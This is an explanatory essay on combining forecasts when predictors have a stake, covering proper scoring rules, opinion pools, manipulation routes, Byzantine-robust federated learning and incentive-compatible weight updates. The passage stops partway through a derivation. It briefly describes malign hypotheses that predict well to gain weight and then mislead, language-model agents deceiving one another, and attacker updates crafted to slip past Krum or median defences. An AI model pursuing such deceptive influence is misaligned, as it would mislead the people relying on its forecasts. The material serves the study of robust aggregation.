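# Combining predictions when the predictors have a stake in the outcome

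## Aggregators, components and what a stake means

Prediction aggregation means combining several forecasts of the same event into one. Weather services, election websites, betting markets and many machine-learning systems do it. A *component* is anything whose output goes into the combination, such as a human expert, a trader, a statistical hypothesis, or a trained model or part of one. An *aggregation rule* turns the components' reports into one prediction or decision, and a component's *weight* is the share of influence the rule gives it.

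Most of the mathematical guarantees for aggregation rules assume that components neither affect the event nor have an interest in how it turns out. A component has a *stake* if one outcome, decision or aggregate prediction would be better for it than another. The prospect of a higher score or more weight also counts as a stake, so a forecaster who is indifferent to the weather still has one if their forecasts are scored.

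### Three aggregators

The easiest aggregator to picture is a panel of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events) who answer questions about the future of AI. An organiser who wants a single number from such a panel can take the average or the median, or give more weight to members with better records. The website FiveThirtyEight used a similar weighting for opinion polls. According to *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020), the site combined pollsters' figures into an election forecast and published scores for the pollsters that correlated with their influence on the forecast.

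The members of a panel can also be machines. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winning bots in a fall 2025 forecasting tournament combined several forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in mid-2026 a system from Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on questions drawn from prediction platforms. The system runs an ensemble of models, and another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

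A *Bayesian mixture* combines forecasts from hypotheses rather than from people on a panel. Each hypothesis is a formula or program that assigns a probability to whatever comes next. Each also has a prior probability, which is how plausible it seemed before any data came in. The mixture's forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, with each weighted by its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the data so far.

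The third case is a *mixture-of-experts network*, a neural network that contains several subnetworks (the "experts") and a gate that computes each expert's weight from the input. Suppose the network must predict the next word of a sentence. One expert gives "bank" a probability of 50%, another gives it 10%, and the gate assigns them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In the simplest design, the network's output is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. The gate may assign quite different weights for the next sentence, whereas the weights in a Bayesian mixture reflect a whole track record. One training process shapes the experts and the gate together, so these experts weren't recruited either.

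### Paying for honest probabilities

A *scoring rule* fixes a forecaster's payment from the probability that the forecaster reported and from what then happened. The rule is *proper* if an honest report brings the highest expected payment, provided the report cannot affect the event. It is *strictly proper* if every other report brings less. Two strictly proper rules turn up everywhere. For a yes-or-no event and a reported probability $p$, they are

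$$S_{\text{Brier}} = -(p-y)^2, \qquad S_{\log} = \begin{cases}\ln p & \text{if the event happens}\\ \ln(1-p) & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The first is the quadratic or Brier score, the second the logarithmic score. In this form higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that most recent work drops the minus signs and treats scores as penalties, which changes nothing of substance. The forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its counterpart Metaculus the logarithmic one.

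With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The quadratic score becomes $2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$, where $i$ is the outcome that occurred; with two outcomes, this is twice the Brier score plus one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score is the negative of the loss developers use to train large language models. The theory of paying forecasters is therefore also relevant to these models.

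Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. The table gives the payment this forecaster should expect from four possible reports, under the two proper rules and under a third rule that charges the absolute error $|p-y|$.

| Reported chance of rain | Brier | Logarithmic | Minus absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
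| 100% | −0.30 | −∞ | −0.30 |

The Brier entry for 90%, for example, combines a 70% chance of losing 0.01 with a 30% chance of losing 0.81. In the first two columns, the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. In the third, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty, so absolute error is not proper. Under the Brier score, a misreport increases the expected loss by the square of its size, so reporting 90% instead of 70% adds 0.2² = 0.04. Small misreports therefore add very little expected loss, and a small stake in the outcome can outweigh it.

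Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and John McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of properness. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he would give his actual subjective probabilities. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to run whatever experiments the client would have run in the weatherman's place. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. Giving the weatherman a stake helped in this case because the stake was the client's own.

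The 1956 paper also stated an assumption that later work has mostly left implicit. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes it as "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the person who asks for the forecast. Every row of the table relies on this assumption, since the chance of rain stays at 70% whatever the forecaster reports. If a report of 90% raised the chance of rain to 90%, its expected Brier score would be −0.09, better than the −0.21 from reporting 70% and leaving the chance unchanged.

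Standard models also assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) calls this assumption "patently false" for many real uses of forecasts, because people ask for forecasts to make decisions, and the experts they ask often prefer a particular decision.

### Weights and regret

A Bayesian mixture pays its components in weight. When an observation $x$ comes in, hypothesis $i$, with weight $w_i$, had given it some probability $P_i(x)$, and its new weight is

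$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(x)}.$$

The numerator rewards a hypothesis for having expected what happened. The denominator rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Here are three hypotheses about a town's weather, each with a fixed daily chance of rain, over two wet days and a dry one:

| Hypothesis | Daily chance of rain | Prior weight | After rain | After more rain | After a dry day |
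|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 90% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Even | 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Dry | 20% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| *Mixture's forecast for the next day* | | 49% | 61% | 70% | 54% |

The wet hypothesis has the most weight after two days but loses its lead after one dry day, because it gave a dry day only a 10% chance. Multiplying a weight by a probability is the same as multiplying it by $e$ raised to the logarithmic score, so this update belongs to a larger family of rules. Freeman and colleagues describe Hedge, a standard aggregation rule that multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the component's loss in that round and $\eta$ is a step size. With logarithmic loss and a step size of 1, Hedge is Bayes' rule.

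The usual yardstick for such rules is *regret*: how much worse the aggregator did than the best single component, judged in hindsight. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i,t},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the aggregator's loss in round $t$ and $\ell_{i,t}$ that of component $i$. (If the aggregator picks components at random, regret is the expected value of this difference.) In the example the mixture's total logarithmic loss over the three days is 2.43. The even hypothesis, the best of the three in hindsight, lost 2.08, so the regret is 0.35. Researchers say that a rule has "no regret" when the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

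Low regret is a weaker guarantee than it seems when components have stakes. The benchmark is the best set of *reports*, so if the best-informed component shaded its reports, matching them is a modest achievement. Freeman and colleagues therefore want rules that are also *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each component does best by reporting what it believes. A regret bound then also holds against the components' beliefs. But both sums in the regret cover only the events that actually took place, so an aggregator can have no regret even if a component changed those events for the worse.

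### Four routes of manipulation

In the mildest form of manipulation, a component *misreports to move the aggregate or to gain weight*. It can choose its report but cannot affect the outcome, and its stake is in influence, reputation or an aggregate closer to some number it favours. Suppose a panel averages five forecasts, and four members say 60% while the fifth believes 40%. If the fifth member reports honestly, the average is 56%. Reporting 0% instead lowers the average to 48%, which is closer to what that member thinks is right.

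Competition for weight is subtler. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting contest, rewarded its top 2% of forecasters with perks such as paid conference travel, and a forecaster who wants those perks cares about beating others as well as about the score. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) found that experts who want a high raw weight have no reason to misreport under standard weight-updating rules with quadratic loss, but do under absolute loss. Freeman and colleagues object that influence depends on a component's *share* of the total weight, since doubling everybody's weight changes nothing. They show that components that want a larger share have a reason to misreport even under quadratic loss. If an expert believes the probability is 50% and all the rivals report 0%, the expert gains by reporting somewhat more than 50%, because a good score brings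 a larger share when the event happens and the rivals are badly wrong.

A component can also *announce a prediction that changes the event*, which is called performative prediction. This requires people who act on the prediction, but the component needs no stake beyond its own score. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run, which depositors read before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the response curve they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that each is still correct after it is announced. Their expected Brier scores are −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09. The score is therefore higher when the outcome is nearly certain, but it is the same whether a run is very unlikely or very likely. In other cases, no announced prediction can be correct. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising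 Covid-19 infections that prompts measures that stop the rise.

When a particular reader will use a forecast to make a choice, a component can *steer the decision*. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the town park if rain is unlikely and in a private banquet hall otherwise. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. Suppose the mayor moves indoors above a 40% chance of rain, the forecaster believes the chance is 30%, and the town pays a flat fee plus $100 times the Brier score. Reporting 41% costs the forecaster $1.21 in expectation, so any larger kickback makes the lie worthwhile. The forecast has no effect on the rain, so McCarthy's assumption about influence holds. The forecaster has a reason to lie because of an *outside stake*, a gain or loss separate from the payment for predicting. Boutilier also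 mentions company divisions that misreport demand to attract research money, and members of hiring committees who misstate the odds that a candidate will go elsewhere.

Finally, a component can *act on the event directly*, or on the instrument that records it. The clearest cases come from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the aggregate forecast. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an anonymous trader on one such market, Polymarket, bet $119 that the temperature in Paris on April 15 would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit. A sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport then recorded a spike that no other station in the area showed, and the trader made $21,398. The French weather service complained to the police of possible tampering, and the investigation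 was still open when NPR reported on it. The influence can also be open, as when the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase ended an earnings call in October 2025 by reading out a list of words on which users had bet $84,000, an incident reported in Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025).

In such cases the component's stake is the payout, and its report may be sincere. Someone who bets on a high temperature reading and plans to hold a hair dryer to the thermometer believes the reading will be high. A rule that ensures honest reports doesn't prevent them from manipulating the outcome.

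### Aims and selection

The forecaster with a cousin in the banquet trade wants a particular outcome. A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture is a mathematical function without desires, but it can come to look as if it prefers an outcome because the aggregation rule or the training process keeps whatever scores well.

Suppose newspapers in a thousand towns each use a model that always announces the same probability of a bank run, 10% in half the towns and 60% in the rest. Suppose also that depositors everywhere respond as in the example of Oesterheld and colleagues. After some years, the publishers drop the models with the worst scores. Most of the remaining models will be ones that announce 10%, because their announcements made their own towns easier to predict. Although no model planned anything, it would seem to an observer that the models had been calming depositors to improve their scores.

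Other ways of training the same kind of model do not have this effect. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a procedure that fits each new prediction to the frequency of outcomes that followed the last one, treating that frequency as given. If the newspaper's model starts at 30%, its forecasts fall to 24.6%, then 19.5%, and continue towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise towards 90%. The starting value determines which of the two fixed points the model reaches, and the procedure never compares their scores.

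So it matters which kind of component an aggregator has. A trader who understands a payment rule can change their conduct in response to it, and may also find a trick that nobody has seen before. A component that only looks purposeful doesn't respond to offers, and its behaviour changes when the process selects for something different. Saying that such a component "has an incentive" is shorthand for saying that the rule favours certain reports. But selection for predictive success may also favour a component that really does pursue an aim. This possibility is the reason for the worry about malign hypotheses, which predict well to gain weight and then predict falsely to influence whoever relies on them.

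## Averages, medians and other ways to pool reports

The harm a component can do in one round by misreporting depends on how far a single report can move the aggregate, whether the component misreports on purpose or because selection favoured misreporting. An *opinion pool* is a fixed formula that turns several probability reports into one, and the common formulas differ greatly in how far one report can move the result. Suppose five components believe that an event has a probability of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and the last of them reports 1 instead of 0.40.

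### What one report can do

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the reports $p_i$, with weights $w_i$ that add up to one:

$$P_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i .$$

Changing one report moves the pooled forecast by the change times that report's weight. With five equally weighted reports, the false report raises the mean by 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12, from 0.30 to 0.42. No single report can move this mean by more than 0.2.

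The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the reports instead of adding them. For a yes-or-no event it is

$$P_{\log} = \frac{\prod_i p_i^{\,w_i}}{\prod_i p_i^{\,w_i} + \prod_i (1-p_i)^{w_i}} .$$

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend geometric pooling for groups whose members all have the same evidence, because it then makes no difference whether new evidence arrives before or after the pooling. Its weakness is that one extreme report can move the pool a long way. Honest reports from the five components give 0.295. If the last one reports 0.99, the pool rises to 0.53, and a report of 0.9999 brings it to 0.74. A report of 1 makes the pool exactly 1, however small that component's weight, because it puts a zero into the second product in the denominator. A report of 0 similarly forces the pool to 0. If one component reports 0 and another 1, the formula gives zero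 divided by zero. Dietrich and List therefore admit only reports strictly between 0 and 1. A designer can also limit reports to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, though one component could still push this pool from 0.295 to 0.53.

The remaining rules start by sorting the reports from lowest to highest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$. The *median* is the middle one. A *quantile rule* picks the report at position $\lceil qn \rceil$ for some fixed $q$ (the brackets mean rounding up), so $q = 0.5$ gives the median of an odd number of reports and $q = 1$ gives the highest report. The *trimmed mean* drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest reports and averages the rest:

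$$P_{\text{trim}} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} p_{(i)} .$$

| Rule | All five honest | Last component reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.295 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Quantile rule, $q = 0.8$ | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Trimmed mean, $k = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Highest report ($q = 1$) | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The trimmed mean looks as safe as the median here only because it was already discarding the last component's report. If the component that believes 0.35 falsely reports 1, the rule discards the 1 and keeps the 0.40. The trimmed mean then rises from 0.30 to 0.317, slightly closer to that component's belief.

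### When lying cannot help

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines this formally. A component can manipulate a rule on a question if the aggregate differs from the component's sincere answer and a false report would move the aggregate toward that answer, with all other reports unchanged. A rule is non-manipulable if no component can ever manipulate it on any question. A component can manipulate the mean whenever it disagrees with the mean and has room to exaggerate. In the example, the component that believes 0.40 can bring the mean to 0.40 by reporting 0.90.

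They prove that a non-manipulable rule must have two properties. The first is *issuewise independence*: the aggregate on a question depends only on the reports about that question. Suppose it also depended on a component's answer to some other question. The component could then keep its sincere answer to the first question, vary its answer to the second, and get two different aggregates on the first. If both lie below its belief, it gains by choosing the answer that produces the higher one. The same reasoning works above its belief, and if the two aggregates lie on either side, switching still counts as a move in the right direction. (The definition ignores overshooting, so it counts some moves that a component might not want to make.)

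The second property, *reinforcement monotonicity*, requires that the aggregate not change when a component changes its report to match it. The mean lacks this property, which can give a component a reason to misreport. If the last component switches from 0.40 to the current mean of 0.30, the mean falls to 0.28. So if that component believes 0.30, an honest report produces a mean of 0.28, while a report of 0.40 produces the 0.30 it believes.

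The median has both properties. A component whose belief is above the median can change the median only by reporting a value below it, which moves the median further from that belief. Quantile rules work the same way but use a different position in the ranking. Both kinds of rule also satisfy Dietrich and List's full conditions for non-manipulability, which are slightly stricter than these two properties.

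Their definition concerns only opportunities, so concluding that components will be honest requires an assumption about preferences, namely that each component wants the aggregate to be close to what it believes. Economists usually work with a broader assumption, *single-peaked preferences*: a component has a favourite value for the aggregate, the peak, and never prefers a value further from the peak to a nearer one on the same side. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) recounts that Hervé Moulin identified every rule that treats components alike and makes it optimal for each to report its peak. Each such rule takes the median of the $n$ reports and $n+1$ fixed numbers, called phantom voters. With five reports there are six phantoms. Putting three at 0 and three at 1 gives the ordinary median. Spacing them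 evenly from 0 to 1, at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, gives a rule that agrees with the mean whenever every report is 0 or 1.

But a component's peak is the aggregate it wants, and Moulin's theorem doesn't require that to match what the component believes. The forecaster with a relative in the banquet trade wants the announced chance of rain to be as high as possible, so that forecaster's peak is 1, and reporting 1 is truthful in the theorem's sense. A rule that elicits peaks perfectly would then reveal what the forecaster wants rather than how likely the forecaster thinks rain is.

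The median still offers some protection because controlling it completely takes a majority of the components. In the five-component example, the components that believe 0.35 and 0.40 cannot raise the median at all. Any one of the other three can raise it from 0.30 by reporting 1, but only to 0.35, the next honest report. Three components that all report 1 make the median 1, whatever the other two report. Passing the non-manipulability test does not guarantee this kind of protection. The rule that picks the highest report passes, since a component that thinks the aggregate is too high cannot lower it, yet any single component that wants a high number can raise the aggregate to 1.

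### Linked questions

Aggregators often need answers to several questions that constrain each other, and there the median runs into trouble. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's productivity, employment and GDP, where the third is the product of the other two:

| | GDP per worker (€ thousand) | Workers (million) | GDP (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
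| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's estimates are consistent with one another, but the medians are not, since 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion, which differs from the median GDP estimate. The averages are inconsistent too, because they imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

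The problem arises for any set of questions with links among three or more of them. Dietrich and List prove that no non-manipulable rule for such a set can meet four demands at once: accept every combination of consistent reports, always return a consistent answer, treat components alike, and stay neutral between two sets of answers when the group splits between them. Their proof shows that non-manipulability requires both of the properties above, and a separate theorem shows that those properties conflict with the four demands.

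Dietrich and List (2023) show in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* that when a group assigns probabilities to more than one event and its negation, no non-manipulable rule can both preserve unanimous opinions and avoid making one predictor a dictator. By a classic theorem from around 1980, only linear pools satisfy both independence and respect for unanimity, and a linear pool violates monotonicity unless one predictor has all the weight. Using the median doesn't solve the problem, because it can produce incoherent probabilities. If three predictors each give 0.8 to a different one of three exclusive outcomes and 0.1 to each of the others, all three medians are 0.1, and they add up to 0.3 instead of 1.

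One partial solution is to take medians only on some questions, the "premises", and calculate the rest from them. With productivity and employment as premises, the experts' collective GDP estimate is 2,756 billion. Nobody can manipulate the premises, but experts can still manipulate the conclusion. For example, Expert 1, who believes GDP is 2,900 billion, can report 27 million workers instead of 25 million. This raises the employment median to 27 million and the GDP estimate to 2,862 billion.

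Laraki and Varloot offer another way around the impossibility theorem when outcomes have a natural order, such as the severity of a volcanic eruption. Each expert states the probability that severity will stay at or below each level, and the rule takes the median at each level separately. These medians never decrease from one level to the next, so they form a coherent distribution, and no expert can move any of them closer to their true estimate by misreporting it. The method avoids the theorem because this guarantee doesn't cover other events, such as an eruption of exactly level 3, whose probability is the difference between two medians. It also requires no payments, which matters when the event is decades away or a wrong decision would be catastrophic.

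### Pooling updates to a model

Machine learning has a version of this problem in which the reports are long lists of numbers. In *federated learning*, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each computes an update, which is a proposed change to every parameter of the model, and a server combines the updates. Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may send anything, because of a fault or an attack, and may collude with others. The theory makes no assumption about such a participant's goals, so it also covers a component that tries to push the aggregate as high as possible.

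Plain averaging does far worse with model updates than with probabilities, because an update has no upper limit. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one bad worker can make any fixed weighted average equal any update, by cancelling the others' contributions and adding its own target. If four honest workers send +1 for some parameter and a fifth sends −9, the average is −1, and the model moves in the wrong direction.

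The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Both tolerate $f$ bad workers among $n$ as long as $n > 2f$. With an honest majority, the median always lies between two honest values. Trimming works if it removes at least $f$ values from each end, because any bad value that survives then has an honest value on either side.

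Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and uses the update with the lowest score. It ignores more distant updates because two colluding workers could defeat a rule that used the distances to all updates. One would send a huge update that drags the average far away, and the other would send that average, which would then be chosen. At most $f$ of the nearest neighbours are bad, so at least $n - 2f - 2$ are honest. The guarantee needs at least one honest neighbour, so $n$ must be at least $2f + 3$. A later rule, Bulyan, applies Krum repeatedly and then trims, and it needs $n \ge 4f + 3$.

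| Rule | Condition | Bad workers tolerated out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | none tolerated | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $n > 2f$ | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | $n > 2f$, trim at least $f$ per end | 5 |
| Krum | $n \ge 2f + 3$ | 4 |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f + 3$ | 2 |

These rules date from 2017 and 2018, and papers from 2026 such as *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) still quote the same conditions for Krum and the trimmed mean. What has changed is the understanding of how little "tolerates" can mean. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) showed that a slightly modified Krum works whenever $f < n/2$, in the sense that the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most

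$$6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the average squared spread of the honest updates. With ten workers, the factor is 6.75 for one bad worker and 18 for four. The bound is a multiple of honest disagreement, so it guarantees little when honest participants have very different data.

The number of parameters also matters. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that an attacker can send an update that looks ordinary in every coordinate but is far off overall. For the coordinate-wise median, the error bound in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million of them. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the limits on the number of bad workers apply to those taking part in each round.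 If 20% of all workers are bad but four of the ten in today's round are, Krum's condition fails, since it requires at least eleven workers when four are bad.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight pooling rules on real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions, in more than 54,000 training runs. With four hospitals, Krum cannot tolerate even one bad participant, and Bulyan is unusable in all the groups. In the skin-lesion data, one centre held 53.4% of the images, so a median that weighted centres by their data copied that centre's update. When that centre attacked, the attack itself lowered the weighted median's accuracy by 25.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points for the unweighted median. Both medians also lost accuracy because the centre's honest data were missing. Weights that reflect real expertise can thus undo a median's protection,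 because the bad participants' share of the weight then has to stay below half.

The median did worse than plain averaging against a subtler attack, reversing their usual order. In Malkani's heart-disease group, a bad hospital shifted each parameter by only one standard deviation of the honest updates. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points of accuracy under the median and 0.3 under plain averaging. An attacker who knows the rule can aim for the middle of the sorted updates, where a small false shift has the most effect.

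### Adversaries on a forecasting panel

Research on combining forecasts began to consider hostile forecasters more recently. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still listed the problem of experts who want to influence the aggregate among the open questions in robust forecast aggregation. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes a field that has since expanded to cover biased, strategic and adversarial experts, and it cites Guo and Kong for work on adversarial experts.

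Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study a panel of $n$ members who each answer yes or no. The honest members are equally accurate, and their errors may be correlated in any way. Up to $k$ members are adversaries who know the truth and everybody's answers, and can coordinate. Guo and Kong look for the aggregator with the smallest worst-case regret, measured against an ideal aggregator that sees only the honest answers and knows how they relate to the truth. Under absolute error, the best rule is the trimmed mean that drops $k$ answers from each end. If seven out of ten members say yes and two may be adversaries, it drops two yeses and two noes and returns 5/6.

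The rule works only while adversaries are a small enough share of the panel, and the limit can be well below half. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand and honest members are right 80% of the time. Guo and Kong's formula then gives a worst-case regret of 0.225 if 10% of the panel is adversarial and 0.35 if 30% is. Above 37.5%, the aggregator does best to ignore the panel. If honest members are right only 60% of the time, that threshold drops to about 17%.

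Guo and Kong also ran a test with 100 image classifiers and added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. Plain averaging quickly got worse as the number of adversaries grew, while majority voting and a randomised version of trimming both stayed around 96% accurate. When a few adversaries answered at random instead, averaging sometimes beat the more cautious rule that Guo and Kong had derived for squared error.

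Probability reports are much harder to protect against adversaries than yes-or-no answers. Suppose 99 experts know nothing and report 50%, one expert knows the answer and reports 100%, and one adversary reports 0%. If the opposite were true, the informed expert would report 0% and the adversary 100%, so the aggregator would receive the same set of numbers. If it has no other way to tell the experts apart, the best it can do is answer 50%. Guo and Kong prove that one adversary can force this result no matter how many honest experts there are, provided the aggregator must allow for panels of this kind.

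### The price of robustness

A pooling rule that limits the effect of one dishonest report also limits the effect of one well-informed report. Suppose five components report honestly. Four report 0.30, and the fifth, which has seen strong evidence, reports 0.95. The median is 0.30, the mean is 0.43 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.48. The logarithmic pool responds most to the well-informed component because it gives extreme reports more influence, which is also why a single report of 1 can force the pooled prediction to 1.

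In *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, Carvalho and Larson (2012) propose a rule in which each component repeatedly averages its opinion with the others', giving more weight to opinions close to its own, until all agree. For reports of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.20, the rule gives about 0.32, compared with a plain mean of 0.38. The lower figure is better if the first component is lying, but worse if that component has information the others lack.

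These pools can miss information even when all the reports agree. If three components start from 50% and each reaches 90% on separate evidence, the combined evidence supports about 99.9%, but the mean, median and logarithmic pool all return 90%. Dietrich and List's 2014 survey recommends multiplying the probabilities in such cases, but a single report of 0 or 1 also determines the product, whatever the other reports are.

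In Malkani's hospital data, the median and Krum were less accurate than plain averaging on the skin-lesion task even without an attacker. Averaging reached 49.6%, the median 44.3% and Krum 23.2%. The median gave the largest centre about half of an equal share of influence, because that centre's updates were the least typical. In the heart-disease group, the smallest hospital lost influence in the same way, although the median was slightly more accurate overall than averaging. Centred clipping, a gentler rule, limits how far each update can move the result instead of discarding the update, and it did almost no harm on any of the three datasets.

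Robust pooling also depends on most reports being right, or at least wrong in different directions. Dietrich and List (2026) prove that the median of a growing group converges on the truth if members err independently and each is less than 50% likely to guess too high and less than 50% likely to guess too low. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, since members share evidence and influences. If misleading evidence makes most members guess too high in one case out of ten, the median will be too high in about one case out of ten, even with a million members. The counting arguments also depend on bad components being unable to change what the honest ones report, which fails for language-model agents that read and deceive one another.

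When most predictors share an error, robust rules can do worse than the mean. Suppose three models trained on the same faulty data report 0.90, while two others correctly report 0.20 and 0.25. The mean is 0.63, the trimmed mean 0.68 and the median 0.90. A designer who knows that the shared error is upward can switch to a lower quantile. Otherwise, the aggregator cannot tell from the five numbers which group is right, and needs a record of how each model did in earlier rounds.

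## Updating weights when components compete for them

An aggregator can use earlier rounds to shift weight towards the components that have predicted well, but this gives the components a reason to compete for weight. Assume for now that the components cannot affect the events and do not care how they turn out, so that their only stake is their weight in later rounds. A good update rule then has to keep regret low and give no component a reason to misreport.

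### How normalising weights breaks honesty

The *multiplicative weights update* is a close relative of Hedge. With $K$ components and step size $\eta$, it works as follows:

1. Every component starts with a raw weight $w_i = 1$.
2. In each round, component $i$ reports a probability $p_i$. The aggregator averages the reports according to the components' shares of the total weight, or it follows one component, picked at random with those shares as probabilities.
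3. When the outcome comes in, component $i$ suffers a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1, and its raw weight becomes $w_i(1-\eta\ell_i)$.
4. The aggregator normalises the weights: it divides each by the total to get new shares $\pi_i = w_i/\sum_j w_j$.

Suppose the loss is the squared error, which is proper. Raw weight falls in proportion to the loss, so a component maximizes its expected raw weight by reporting honestly. This no longer holds for the weight after step 4, because the aggregator divides by a total that depends on the outcome.

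In the example of Freeman and colleagues, one component believes 0.5 and its rivals all report 0. Take two rivals and a step size of 0.5. If the event happens, each rival's raw weight drops to 0.5; otherwise it stays at 1. The first component's expected share after reporting $p$ is therefore

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1-\frac12(1-p)^2}{2-\frac12(1-p)^2}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1-\frac12p^2}{3-\frac12p^2}.$$

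| Report | Share if the event happens | Share if it does not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 46.67% | 30.43% | 38.55% |
| 0.53 | 47.08% | 30.06% | 38.57% |
| 0.60 | 47.92% | 29.08% | 38.50% |

The best report is about 0.53. Starting from the honest report, an extra 0.01 of raw weight adds 0.28 percentage points of share if the event happens, but only 0.24 if it does not.

The gain from lying in this example is less than 0.02 percentage points, but the lie itself can be large. With a hundred rivals that report 0, the best report rises to about 0.66.

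A Bayesian mixture can reward a component for exaggerating. It multiplies each component's raw weight by the probability that component gave to what happened. A component that believes an event is 70% likely and wants the highest expected raw weight next round therefore chooses its report $p$ to maximise $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, and reports 100%. Reporting 70% would maximise the expected *logarithm* of the raw weight. Over many rounds, the logarithm better predicts which components survive, because one that always reports 100% loses all its weight the first time the event doesn't happen. But a component that needs a lot of weight only once may still prefer to take that risk.

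### Weight as a wager

The repair that Freeman and colleagues propose comes from betting. In a *wagering mechanism*, participants put down money along with their forecasts, and the mechanism redistributes the pot once the outcome comes in. One such mechanism pays participant $i$, whose stake $w_i$ is a share of a pot of size one,

$$w_i\Bigl(1-\ell_i+\sum_j w_j\ell_j\Bigr).$$

Participants profit if their prediction loss is below the stake-weighted average. The payments always add up to the pot, so no normalisation is needed afterwards.

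Freeman and colleagues treat a component's share of weight as its money. They let it stake only a fraction $\eta$ of that share in each round, because a component that staked everything could lose nearly all its weight in one bad round and take a long time to recover. This gives their *Weighted-Score Update*:

$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\pi_{i,t}\,(1-\eta L_{i,t}),\qquad L_{i,t}=\ell_{i,t}-\sum_j\pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}.$$

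$L_{i,t}$ is the component's relative loss, meaning its own loss minus the weighted average loss. The formula looks like multiplicative weights with relative loss in place of loss. To see why it is incentive-compatible, collect everything that depends on component $i$'s report:

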